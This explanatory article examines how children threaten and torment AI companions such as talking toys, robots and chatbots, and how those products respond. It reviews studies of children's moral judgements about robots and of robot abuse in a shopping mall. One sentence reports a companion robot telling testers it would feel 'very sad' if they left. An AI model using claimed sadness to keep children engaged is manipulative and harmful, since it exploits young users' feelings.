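# How Companion AI Should Respond When Children Test It with Threats and Cruelty

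## What is happening when a child threatens or torments an AI companion?

Companion AI means a toy, robot or chatbot that holds personal, continuing conversations with its user. Much of what children say to these products is friendly, such as asking a plush toy its name, birthday or favourite colour. Children can also be hostile. A child might tell a talking bear "I'm going to drown you", type "you're stupid and nobody likes you" to a chatbot, or hold a toy upside down to hear whether it protests. Such behaviour was familiar enough by 2017 that researchers at the MIT Media Lab titled a paper on children and talking devices "Hey Google, is it OK if I eat you?"

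A good deal of hostility towards machines is probing, which means saying or doing something hostile to find out how the machine reacts or what it is. Some hostility is not probing, even though the words can be exactly the same.

*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes this behavior with toys now on sale. In two sessions in October 2025, eight children aged 6 to 11 played with Grem, Grok and Gabbo, plush toys from the company Curio that run on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. (This Grok is a stuffed rocket, unrelated to the chatbot.) One girl, called Ivy in the paper, joked about throwing her toy in the ocean. A boy called Joon, drawing comics about what might happen next, put Grok in water as a "timeout" because the toy "did not work" and "did not listen". One of his comics shows the toy going into the ocean under the label "bad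 quality", with a note that Grok is overpriced. Joon was using the threat of drowning both to punish the toy and to complain about it as a product.

Curiosity is the most innocent explanation. A child who wonders whether an AI companion minds being mistreated can learn more by threatening it than by asking politely. In the Curio sessions, Elias tickled a toy's toes and was disappointed that it didn't react. Joon set a toy harder and harder sums, got as far as "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5", and cheered when it could not follow him. Logan told a toy it was evil, then asked it whether it was. When the toy said no, he asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" and the toy conceded the point.

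The drowning may also be part of a story in which the child wants the companion to play a role. Pretend aggression, broken toys and reversals of power are ordinary when children play together. But it can be hard to tell pretending from giving orders. Two boys who couldn't get Grok to be quiet told it, "Stop. You're arrested", which is both a line from a game and an attempt to silence it.

A child's bid for power can be open. Elias told Grok that he was in college and it was in pre-K, and he corrected the toy each time it tried to make this cheerful. Children spend most of the day following other people's orders, and a talking toy is one of the few things in the house that they outrank. Imitation is harder to prove from a transcript, but the children asked whether they could put the toys in timeout, which is something adults do to children. A child can likewise hear "nobody likes you" on the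 playground and repeat it to a toy at home.

Sometimes the child is angry. The Curio toys shut down when a child says "go to sleep". Elias tried "go to bed" and several other versions, then complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Nina banged hers on the head and told it to wake up while trying to get a song out of it. Joon said repeatedly that he wanted to "kill" Grok. An adult in the room could usually tell these cases apart by the child's face and what had happened a minute earlier, but the toy has only a microphone and, at best, a record of the conversation.

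The toys answered nearly all of this with friendliness, and often with an apology. Dangol and colleagues think the lack of consequences encouraged the children to go further. That is plausible, but no toy in the study pushed back, so the study cannot show that a firmer one would have calmed the children down. The toys also kept interrupting and mishearing, which is enough on its own to make a child hostile, and other children were there to laugh. The study included eight children, who used one company's toys with adult researchers beside them.

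### The products and the children who use them

Children threaten or torment three kinds of AI companion. Talking toys, such as Curio's toys and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu, are plush animals, dolls and figures with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. Home robots add a screen, wheels or moving parts. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) describes two of them: Miko, a plastic robot whose maker sells it as a child's "new best friend", and Loona, a small robot pet on wheels. Chatbots run on a phone or computer. Some companies build theirs for companionship, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes a companion when a child talks to it as one. A child can soak a toy or block a robot's path, but can torment a chatbot only through conversation.

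Among AI companions, toys are aimed at the youngest children. Raicu, in *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*, quotes a consumer group's finding that companies market AI toys for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the same technology as adult chatbots. Age labels are a poor guide to who the toys are for, since Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found toys labeled 13+ whose advertising shows children aged 3 to 8.

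Estimates of how many children have an AI companion depend heavily on the definition. *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, counts robots such as Miko 3 as toys. It reports a nationally representative American poll of parents with children aged 8 and under, in which nearly half had bought an AI toy or considered it. *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (Klein, 2026) adds that 15% of the 1,004 parents had already bought one and another 10% definitely planned to. In Britain, The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 1,000 parents, which found that 50% of children aged 16 and under had an AI toy or learning device. That category includes smart tablets, so the figure is little help in estimating how many have companions.

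A survey of children found much higher chatbot use than an earlier survey of parents. Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* reports on a May 2025 survey of American parents, who said that 3% of children aged 5 to 7 used chatbots, along with 7% of those aged 8 to 10 and 15% of those aged 11 to 12. Voice assistants were much more common, at 37% of all children up to 12. Ten months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked 1,204 children directly, and 58% of those aged 9 to 12 said they had used a chatbot, as did 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Use probably grew between the surveys, and parents probably miss some of it, but the surveys differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap comes from each.

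Most of that use is not for companionship. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media asked a broader question and got a higher number. It found that 37% of the young people who used any AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, including 29% of users aged 9 to 12. One wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." Neither survey measured how many had insulted or threatened a chatbot.

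### How a companion arrives at its reply

When a child says "I'm going to drown you" to a talking toy, speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The product adds that text to a longer document, which normally holds the conversation so far, perhaps some notes saved from earlier days, and instructions from the maker that the child never sees. The instructions describe a persona, meaning the name, character and manner that the replies should have. The document goes to a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model continues the document with a reply, one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a probability and the software picks among the likely ones, so the same threat can get a different answer the next time. Many products then filter the reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

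The toys' errors make it easier to see how they work. When Joon talked about killing Grok, the toy took it as "killing rocks" and carried on with unrelated information. University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes similar errors when researchers filmed 14 young children with Gabbo. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered that it was "a happy little bot". When a five-year-old told the toy that they loved it, it answered with a reminder to make sure that "interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". That reads like wording from a safety rule that had leaked into the conversation, though the cause isn't known.

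The maker's choice shows most clearly in the persona. Dangol and colleagues note that Grem, Grok and Gabbo share the same core conversational AI. Curio presents one as a fearless rocket, another as a warm-hearted and wise companion, and the third as a robot that sparks creativity. The underlying model need not be specific to toys. Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, an advisory from a children's advocacy group that opposes these products, lists Curio and the maker of Loona as users of OpenAI's technology.

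The same model can respond differently to the same child's threat depending on how the maker describes its character. If the instructions describe a cheerful rocket who always keeps the fun going, a threat to drown it will tend to produce a joke about splashing. If they describe a gentle friend with deep feelings, the most likely reply is some kind of plea. If they describe a talking machine that is honest about being one, it may reply that it can't drown, although water would wreck its speaker. Responses to physical testing also depend on the design, since a toy can only protest at being upside down if somebody gave it a sensor to detect that and a line to say.

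The maker's control is loose because it shapes which replies are likely but doesn't write each one. Its influence can also weaken during a conversation. In an account collected by the AI Incident Database, the safeguards on a talking bear called Kumma weakened the longer a tester spoke to it. A toy's manner also depends partly on whoever trained the model. Raicu recounts NBC News's tests of a plush toy that would lower its voice and insist that Taiwan was part of China. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the toymaker or the model's developer was responsible for that, but one of them was. A maker who gives no instruction about cruelty has in effect accepted whatever the model does by default.

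### What the replies resemble, and what they could be

Developmental psychologists, following Martin Hoffman's work in the 1960s, sort parents' responses to a child's cruelty into three kinds. Suppose a boy shoves his sister off a swing.

- Induction explains how the act affected someone else: "She landed on her arm and it hurts, and now she's scared to get back on."
- Power assertion relies on force, threat or punishment. The parent marches him indoors and cancels television for the evening.
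- Love withdrawal shows coldness or withholds affection. The parent turns away and says, "I don't want to be near you when you're like this."

Machine replies fit these categories fairly easily. A toy that cries "Ow, you're hurting me!" sounds like it is using induction. But the parent is pointing to a fact the boy can check, since his sister's arm really does hurt, while the toy is producing simulated distress, meaning words, sounds or movements that present a machine as hurt, sad or afraid, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. A robot that threatens to lock its games for the day is using a weak form of power assertion, since the child can often switch it off first. "I don't want to be your friend any more" is love withdrawal, and it could come from a product that has been telling the child it loves them, as Klein reports some toys do. It is uncertain how far findings about parents apply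 to toys, because a child depends on a parent's approval in a way that they don't depend on a toy's.

The distinction helps in evaluating design proposals. Dangol and colleagues ask how toys might "set boundaries, express resistance, or signal discomfort". A toy can set a boundary without claiming to feel anything, but signalling discomfort does make that claim, or at least a child will hear it that way.

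A companion has roughly eight replies open to it. Here is what each might look like after "I'm going to drown you":

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Silence, or the next line of the story |
| Deflect | "Splish splash! Want to hear a joke about a fish?" |
| Show pain | "No, please don't! I'm scared of the water!" |
| Show anger | "How dare you! You're a horrible child." |
| Explain | "I'm a machine, so I can't drown. Water would break my speaker, though." |
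| Set a limit | "I won't play a game about drowning me. We can do the pirate story, or stop for now." |
| End the talk | "I'm stopping here. You can start me again after lunch." |
| Bring in an adult | "Let's ask your dad to come and talk about this," or an alert to a parent's phone |

Companies already sell toys that respond in several of these ways. The Curio toys mostly deflected and sometimes apologized. Miko 3 has shown something like pain, though the provocation was different. According to the AI Incident Database, it told testers it would feel "very sad" if they left.

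A companion can combine these replies, and its wording can change which kind of discipline a reply amounts to. Limit-setting means calmly saying what the companion will not go along with and what happens next, which can include ending the conversation. Ending it by going silent, as if offended, is much closer to love withdrawal. A companion can bring in an adult only if it has a working way to reach one. Curio's app already logs what children say to its toys, but the logs don't help until a parent opens them, and that delay is most serious when the threat has less to do with the toy than with something happening to the child.

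## Do children believe a machine can be hurt, and that hurting it is wrong?

The effect of a toy's cry of pain depends partly on whether the child believes the toy can feel pain or fear, and whether the child believes hurting it is wrong. A child can hold either belief without the other. Children might object to hurting a toy for its own sake, or because toys cost money and belong to somebody, but only those with the first reason are granting it moral standing. Researchers have mostly asked about robots. Most children under about 10 object to hurting a robot, and many of them think it can feel. Adolescents are more divided. It is harder to tell how literally the younger children mean what they say.

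### The robot in the closet

The best-known experiment on the subject used Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot from a Japanese laboratory. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced it to 90 children at the University of Washington, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie. It greeted the child by name, shook hands, explained some coral in an aquarium and won an argument with the experimenter about where the coral came from. It also complimented the child's shoes, got their colour wrong and apologised. Then the two played I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave.

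Robovie could not have done this on its own, so hidden operators controlled its speech and movements, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz. The method gave every child nearly the same session, and it fooled most of them. When the interviewer later mentioned another child who thought somebody at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% said that child was wrong.

In the next round of I Spy, while Robovie was guessing, a second experimenter walked in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied, "You're just a robot. It doesn't matter to you." Robovie answered that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. The experimenter then led it by the arm to the closet, where Robovie said, "I'm scared of being in the closet. It's dark in there," and begged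 not to go in. The session ended once Robovie was in the closet.

More than half of the children looked at the first experimenter when Robovie was put in the closet, but only a few said anything in response. Their silence may have more to do with how children behave around adults in a laboratory than with what they thought of Robovie, because 54% said in the 50-minute interview that followed that it had not been all right to put Robovie in the closet. The figure was 98% for a person in a similar situation and zero for a broom.

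Most of the children said that Robovie had feelings (60%) and could be sad (64%). Even more said that it was wrong to stop Robovie's turn in the game (73%), and 88% agreed with Robovie that this was unfair. Yet only 14% said that a person could not own Robovie, and only 11% said that a person could not sell it. The children seem to have thought of it as something that people can buy but should still treat fairly. When the interviewer asked whether it was alive, 38% would not say yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not".

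The 15-year-olds were the most sceptical. Only 37% of them objected to putting Robovie in the closet, compared with 57% of the 9-year-olds and 70% of the 12-year-olds. Similarly, 43% of the 15-year-olds believed Robovie had feelings, compared with 67% of the 9-year-olds and 70% of the 12-year-olds.

All these figures come from children who had just heard Robovie say that it was hurt and afraid. No comparison group saw Robovie go into the closet silently, so Kahn and colleagues cannot separate what children believed about the robot from what they accepted on its word. The children also had a reason to trust Robovie, since they had heard the experimenter admit that it was right about the coral. The question that drew 88% agreement repeated Robovie's own complaint to the child. The experiment is good evidence about how children judge a robot that pleads, though nearly half of them did not clearly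 object to the closet even after hearing it plead.

### What makes a judgement a moral one

A child can say that something is "not all right" for many reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the robot. Kahn and colleagues therefore applied three criteria, which they took from the psychologist Elliot Turiel's research on how children tell moral rules from mere conventions. Wearing pyjamas to school breaks a convention, and most children accept that it would be fine at a school that allowed it. Hitting a classmate is different, because children think it wrong even where everybody does it. To count as making a moral judgement about Robovie, a child had to do three things:

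1. say that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right;
2. say that it would still be not all right in a faraway country where people put robots in closets all the time;
3. give a reason that concerned fairness to Robovie or its welfare.

Only 31% of the children met all three criteria for Robovie. A child who thought each country could decide for itself would fail the second, and one who said "you'd get in trouble" or worried about the cost of repairs would fail the third.

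Only 31% of the children met all three criteria for Robovie, but only 74% met them for a person in the closet. Either some children struggle to explain themselves in an interview, or putting someone in a closet is a fairly mild wrong. Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, favours the second explanation and argues that the scene probably drew out only part of the children's concern for the robot as well. On that view, Robovie's 31% should be compared with 74% rather than with 100%.

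Earlier studies of robot dogs show why researchers wanted a stricter test. Melson and colleagues let 72 children aged 7 to 15 play with AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, and with a live Australian Shepherd. On average, 76% gave answers that the researchers counted as granting AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for the real dog. But the questions included whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. Kahn, who also worked on that study, later conceded with his colleagues that a child might give the same answers about an expensive computer.

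### A robot that reports damage instead of pain

Shen, who had also worked on the closet experiment, later tested RoboMe, a robot that families could buy. It stood about 12 inches tall and had an iPhone for a face. It ran without a hidden operator, understood only a few questions and often answered a different question from the one asked. The 120 participants, half aged 8 to 9 and half aged 14 to 15, knew it as Momo. Half of each age group met the robot, and the other half met the same face and voice on an iPhone in a stand.

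After about eight minutes of chat, jokes and music, an assistant came in to fetch a book and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo replied with its age. The assistant tried five times in all, said this was frustrating, hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed, went blank and said it had lost some of its memory, but did not say it was in pain or afraid. Shen then applied the same three criteria to the blow and asked the children to imagine someone hitting a person or a basic mobile phone in the same way.

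| What the assistant hit | Age | Said it was not all right | Met all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momo, the robot | 8–9 | 100% | 93% |
| | 14–15 | 90% | 43% |
| Momo, on a phone screen | 8–9 | 100% | 47% |
| | 14–15 | 57% | 17% |
| A basic phone (imagined) | 8–9 | 68% | 4% |
| | 14–15 | 38% | 0% |
| A person (imagined) | 8–9 | 100% | 98% |
| | 14–15 | 97% | 92% |

The criteria are needed because a child can object to hitting something without objecting for its sake. About two-thirds of the younger children said it was not all right to hit a basic phone, but almost none of them objected for the phone's sake. With the robot, nearly all of the younger children objected for its sake.

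The jump from 31% for Robovie to 93% for Momo does not mean that children cared more about the simpler robot, because a blow to the head is more clearly harmful than being put in a closet, the age groups differed, and Shen accepted more kinds of reasons as moral. A child could meet the third criterion just by saying that Momo had feelings, or that somebody had programmed feelings into it. With the traditional, narrower list of reasons, Momo's figures fall to 77% for the 8- and 9-year-olds and 30% for the older group. Most of the younger children still met the criteria, even though Momo never pleaded.

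Of the children who met all three criteria for the robot, about a third of the younger ones and half of the older ones gave reasons involving what Shen calls artificial emotion. One 14-year-old thought that Momo "cared a little bit, like it's programmed to", but was not sure that its feelings were real. Another had no such doubts and argued that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". These teenagers knew that Momo was running a program, but didn't think this settled whether it had feelings. A companion may therefore not clear things up by telling a child it is only a machine.

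### Thinking, feeling and growing up

Momo still reported that something bad had happened to it, whereas the robot in the stories used in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports nothing. The paper's four experiments distinguish two kinds of mental capacity, agency (planning, remembering, communicating and self-control) and experience (feeling fear, hunger, anger or happiness). In earlier research, adults tended to hold whatever had agency responsible for its actions, and to think that whatever had experience deserved protection from harm. They saw robots as having some agency and very little experience.

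In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 saw an illustrated story about Drew. For some, Drew was a boy, for others a robot and for the rest a toy bear. Another boy, Matt, pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. The researchers asked whether each act had hurt Drew and, if so, how much: "a teeny bit, a little bit, or a lot". They scored the answers from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot", and scored answers to questions about Drew's mind the same way. In the second experiment, 156 American adults answered the same questions online.

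| Average score, 0 to 3 | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: how much it hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: how much it hurt | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Children: agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Adults: agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Children: experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Adults: experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Children and adults broadly agree that a robot can think, but they disagree about whether it can feel. Adults rated the robot's capacity to feel about the same as a toy bear's, while children rated it well above the bear's, though below a boy's. The children also thought that someone who hurt the robot deserved about as much punishment as for hurting the boy, and clearly less for hurting the bear. So children can think a robot has been hurt even if it doesn't claim to be suffering.

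However, the bear's score for hurt is suspiciously high. Children who gave the bear little capacity to feel still said, on average, that Matt had hurt it "a little bit". When Reinecke and colleagues counted only yes or no answers, they found no reliable difference between the boy, the robot and the bear. Perhaps the children were partly following the story, in which someone is mean to a character named Drew. Young children also tend to say yes to adults, which may have raised the bear's score.

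The third experiment addressed part of this problem by asking whether it was "okay" for Matt to do what he did, so that "yes" was the less caring answer. This time 148 children aged 5 to 10 each heard about the boy, the robot and the bear, so they could compare them. Overall they thought it more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, and more acceptable still to mistreat the bear. The gap between boy and robot widened with age. Older children credited the robot with less hunger and fear than younger children did, and with less agency too, though agency declined less steeply.

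Children who thought that Drew could feel less were readier to say that the mistreatment was okay, and beliefs about experience predicted their answers better than beliefs about agency did. Children may stop caring about robots because they stop believing that robots feel, but the experiment did not change anyone's beliefs to see whether the judgements would follow. Children also became more permissive about the toy bear as they got older, so part of the change may be a growing preference for humans over everything else.

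Sommer and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2019, when they asked 4- to 10-year-olds about living things, robots and ordinary objects. The children thought it wrong to harm a robot but worse to harm a living creature, and younger children credited robots with more of a mind than older children did. The children also thought physically hurting a dog was as wrong as physically hurting a child.

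### When it is wrong to hit a vacuum cleaner

When children know a machine from home, their beliefs about whether it can feel are less closely tied to their judgments about whether hurting it is wrong. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of Nao (a small humanoid robot often used in research), Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant) and Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner). The children then said whether each could, for example, feel pain, get scared or think, and whether it was okay to hit it or yell at it. The scale again ran from 0 to 3.

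On average, the children gave Nao 0.83 for experience and Roomba 0.35. Both scores are below "a little bit", which suggests that children don't see feelings in every machine that moves. For thinking and related abilities, Nao scored 1.19, Alexa 1.06 and Roomba 0.66. Yet the children rated hitting and yelling at the machines as almost equally wrong, at 1.92 for Nao, 1.95 for Alexa and 1.84 for Roomba, all close to "not okay a medium amount".

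If children objected to mistreating machines only because machines can feel, they would have protected Roomba much less than Nao. Part of the explanation is probably that the devices are property. Flanagan told the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences that a household device is also "a piece of property". One 10-year-old said that yelling was not okay because "the microphone sensors might break", while another said that "the robot will actually feel really sad". The two could have given identical ratings for these different reasons. The study did not apply the three criteria, so it doesn't show how many children reasoned each way. Feelings did play some part, since children who credited a device with more capacity to feel also tended to think it deserved better treatment.

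All of these ratings fell with age. Experience with the technology did not seem to explain the drop, since Flanagan and colleagues found that children who had encountered more kinds of device answered no differently from those who had encountered fewer. Their measure was crude, however, because parents only ticked off types of device and did not say how often or how the child used them. Some children had clearly learned from their own tests. A 6-year-old explained why Alexa can't get upset by saying, "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that.'" If the device had sobbed instead, the same child might have concluded that it can get upset.

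### Companions with and without bodies

Most of this evidence concerns machines with a face and limbs, and a chatbot has neither. Shen's experiment makes the most direct comparison, because Momo's face, voice and conversation were the same with and without the robot's body. The share of 8- and 9-year-olds who met all three criteria fell from 93% with the body to 47% without it. But the harm was a blow with a book, and hitting a phone may not do anything to the character on its screen.

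Insults are a fairer test of how children judge the treatment of a chatbot. Shen describes a 2008 experiment by Freier in which 8- and 9-year-olds watched a researcher play noughts and crosses against an animated character on a screen. When the researcher called the character stupid for making a bad move, it replied that this had hurt its feelings and that it deserved respect. 90% of the children judged the insult wrong and said it would be wrong elsewhere too. Freier did not require them to give a moral reason, so his figure is not comparable with Shen's 47%, and his character objected to its treatment, just as Robovie did. Still, children evidently can think that someone has wronged a machine even when it has no physical body.

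Children may even think a machine can be upset but not injured. In the study by Flanagan and colleagues, children's answers about whether Nao and Roomba could get upset went together with their answers about pain and hunger. For Alexa, answers about getting upset went together with answers about thinking instead. If children see chatbots the same way, they could think it is worse to tell one "nobody likes you" than "I'm going to drown you".

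Talking toys combine features that these experiments studied separately. The toy bear in the Drew stories had no voice or machinery, and children attributed less of a mind to it than to the robot. A plush toy that runs on a language model looks like the bear and talks better than Momo did. The closet experiment has become more relevant in one respect, because a language model can now converse as freely as Robovie appeared to, without a hidden operator. Shen wrote in 2015 that no real robot could do this. Reinecke and colleagues expect children's judgements to vary by technology, and warn that their own findings may not extend to chatbots. None of these experiments followed a child who had talked to the same companion every day for months. That much contact could make the companion seem more like a friend or expose more of its mistakes.

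### Are young children only pretending?

A 5-year-old who says that a teddy bear is hungry does not usually expect it to starve, and the same child's concern for a robot may also be pretend. The psychologist Herbert Clark made a similar argument about people in general, comparing robots to characters in a play. An audience can grieve for King Lear without believing that the actor has lost a daughter, and people may likewise treat a robot as hurt without believing that it is.

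Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that pretending explains their results. The children kept to their views through an hour-long session, even when the interviewer pressed them for clearer reasons. They treated Robovie in ways that matched what they said about it. A separate study by Severson had asked children directly whether they were pretending. None of these reasons is decisive. Children can keep up a game for much longer than an hour, and they hug dolls as well as robots.

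Severson's study should be the best of the three, but accounts of it conflict. She let 52 children aged 7 and 10 play with Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and then asked them about Pleo, a dog, a stuffed animal, a tree and a computer. Whenever a child credited one of them with something, such as feeling a touch, she asked whether the child had to pretend. Kahn and colleagues, including Severson, report that children said they were pretending about things like the stuffed animal but not about Pleo. Shen reports that children rarely said they were pretending about anything, which surprised Severson and led her to conclude that her method had probably not tapped their tendency to pretend. On Shen's account, the children were answering sincerely, and so credited the stuffed animal with little. But if the question detected so little pretending about anything, it is weak evidence that the children weren't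 pretending about Pleo.

The fourth experiment by Reinecke and colleagues tested whether children were only pretending to care about a robot, since they would presumably stop pretending if it meant giving up part of a prize. In the experiment, 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens at a time, which they could keep or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or, this time, a rock. They could spend the tokens they kept on a prize. The children gave the rock significantly less than they gave the boy or the robot. No other difference between recipients was statistically significant, including the one between the robot and the bear. Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock than younger children did. Children also tended to give more to a recipient if they thought it had more of a mind.

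Some children gave tokens to the rock, though they probably didn't think it would enjoy them. The researchers note that an adult watched every choice, which may have made the children more generous than they would have been alone. Some may also have found it funny to give tokens to a rock. Giving up tokens was too small a sacrifice to rule out play, so the tokens given to the robot don't prove sincere concern either.

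What children do when they are free to be rough may be more revealing. In 2006 Kahn, Friedman and colleagues let 80 preschoolers play with the robot dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog. In interviews the children said much the same about the two, and they granted AIBO moral standing in 63% of their answers about it. But they threw or roughly handled the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. They also tried to get a response from AIBO 683 times, compared with 180 for the stuffed dog. Some of the gentleness may have been caution around an unfamiliar machine that moved by itself, but the children were plainly not treating AIBO as just another stuffed animal.

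Pretence is also a poor explanation for what the older children said. A 14-year-old who argues that programmed sadness is still sadness is stating a position, and may hold it firmly. The 9- to 15-year-olds who denied that anyone was controlling Robovie were mistaken rather than pretending, and a child who thinks a robot chooses its own words has more reason than most to believe it when it says it is scared.

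The youngest children may believe and pretend at the same time that a machine can be hurt. Severson and Carlson (2010) point out that people use imagination to take another's perspective, which is part of what makes them care about others, and that children also use it for make-believe. A 5-year-old who imagines that a toy is frightened could be doing some of both, and might not be able to say how much of each. Even a sincere answer would not guarantee gentle treatment, since some children who say that a robot can suffer go on hitting it.

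## Why do children mistreat machines they think can feel?

Children who mistreat a machine mostly seem to do it because they enjoy it, want to see what happens or are following other children. Thinking that the machine can feel doesn't reliably stop them, and it may make the machine's reaction more interesting to them. The best evidence comes from young children who attacked a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Researchers know much less about why children are cruel to chatbots, and most of what they know is about teenagers.

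### The robot in the shopping mall

The robot was a Robovie 2, a version of the humanoid in the closet experiment, and researchers had it patrol a shopping complex in Osaka. If someone blocked its way, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the opposite way. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes groups of unsupervised children deliberately obstructing it, then kicking, punching and shaking it. One child called it an idiot eight times. A couple of times, a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

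Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues asked some of these children why they abused the robot. Their definition of abuse required frequently repeated offences against the robot's role or its human-like features. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes the definition and lists behaviour the researchers saw, including persistent obstruction, abusive language, punching, and bending the joints of the robot's arms and head. The researchers interviewed only children whose abuse was serious and included physical contact. Over 13 days they obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged 5 to 9.

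Of these children, 74% described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like. About half thought it could perceive what they were doing to it, and IEEE Spectrum reports that half thought their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for it. Eight children (35%) said they enjoyed mistreating the robot, five (22%) were curious about how it would react, and four (17%) attributed their behaviour to other people. These percentages are based on a small number of interviews.

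In the IEEE Spectrum article, robot ethics researcher Kate Darling concluded that most of the children saw the robot as lifelike and abused it anyway. That is true, but Robovie has a head and two arms, so a child who calls it human-like may only be describing its shape. The question of why children would hurt something they believe can suffer applies to about half of them, since the others apparently saw no suffering.

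The interviews also can't show whether believing in a robot's feelings makes abuse more or less likely, because Nomura and colleagues did not interview children who left the robot alone. Some of those children may have stayed away because they thought abuse would hurt it. The children interviewed at the mall may not have been entirely honest about their reasons either, because an adult was asking them to explain bad behaviour, which might tempt a child to say "I was curious" instead of "I liked it". But more of them admitted to enjoying it than said they were curious, so they probably weren't just looking for excuses.

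Some children kept hitting a robot they thought could suffer, which is not very surprising, since children also hit brothers and sisters they know can feel. A child can think an act is wrong and still want to do it, think it hurts only a little, or decide that the robot deserved it. The children also had little reason to fear the consequences, because Robovie responded to bad treatment by asking politely and then leaving.

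Curiosity may have the opposite effect, because a machine that might have feelings gives a child more to find out. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes earlier research which found that children and adolescents ask chatbots questions they already know the answers to, to see what the AI knows. A child can test for feelings in a similar way. During the Curio sessions described earlier, Dangol and colleagues heard children ask the toys to "get mad". The toys declined and said they were there to chat and have fun, so the children didn't find out whether a toy could get angry.

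Curiosity explains a child's first insult better than the eighth. By then the child has usually learned how the robot responds, and is more likely to be insulting it for fun or to show off. The motive is less clear when the companion runs on a language model, because its answers vary and the child may keep going just to hear a new one.

Adults also play with a machine's objections. In a field study described in *Too good to be true* (2024), the humanoid robot Nao offered passers-by free gifts. Nine people touched it uninvited, and eight of them repeatedly pressed its power button. When people touched it or stole cookies, Nao told them not to. Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters had to step in. Nobody mistreated the human who took the robot's place in other parts of the study. These people probably didn't think they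 were hurting Nao, but their amusement shows how a protest can become part of the game.

### How the abuse escalates

Few children probably approached Robovie already planning to hit it with a bottle. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) examines how children get from a first encounter to serious violence. Yamada and Kanda had also worked on the mall interviews. The team began with nine children who had seriously abused a robot and followed each one from first meeting it to leaving it. They used the Trajectory Equifinality Model, which maps the different routes people take to the same outcome.

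From these nine cases they built a model with four stages. They also identified five "social guides", meaning things other people do that help to move a child into a stage:

1. **Approach.** The child comes up to the robot. The presence of other children encourages this.
2. **Mild abuse.** The child starts to mistreat the robot in minor ways. The guide here is another child doing the same.
3. **Physical abuse.** The child attacks the robot physically after another child has set the example.
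4. **Severe abuse.** The violence gets worse. This stage has two guides, which are another child joining in and encouragement from others.

Nine children who all became violent cannot show how common any of this is, or whether children do the same things when they are alone, so the researchers tested the model on many more. For the first three guides, they coded the behaviour of 522 children who visited the area during 12 hours of observation. For the last two, they studied the 363 children who physically abused the robot in 40 hours of data. That is about nine such children an hour, so if those hours were typical, physical abuse was not rare. All five guides were associated with the behaviour the model predicted.

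These associations don't prove that the other children caused the abuse. Friends tend to resemble each other, so two boys who like rough play may arrive together and both kick the robot without either copying the other. A crowd may also gather when the robot is doing something interesting or when parents are busy elsewhere. Children may even cheer because somebody has already started hitting harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign children to meet the robot either alone or alongside a child who was mistreating it.

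Imitation is still a plausible partial explanation. Each kind of abuse, mild or physical, occurred with more of the same kind, as one would expect if newcomers were copying what they saw. In a talk called *An Escalation Model of Robot Bullying*, Yamada (2022) compared the process to bullying between people, which also tends to get worse gradually. Yamada hoped that understanding the steps would let people intervene before the abuse became serious.

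Only 17% of the children interviewed at the mall gave other people as their reason for mistreating the robot, which seems low if company matters as much as the model suggests. But children don't always notice what influences them, and a child who says "it was fun" may mean that it was fun to do with friends. Observations of the robot also suggest that company matters. According to IEEE Spectrum, children abused it mainly when they were in groups and no adults were nearby, and the researchers used this pattern to program an escape system.

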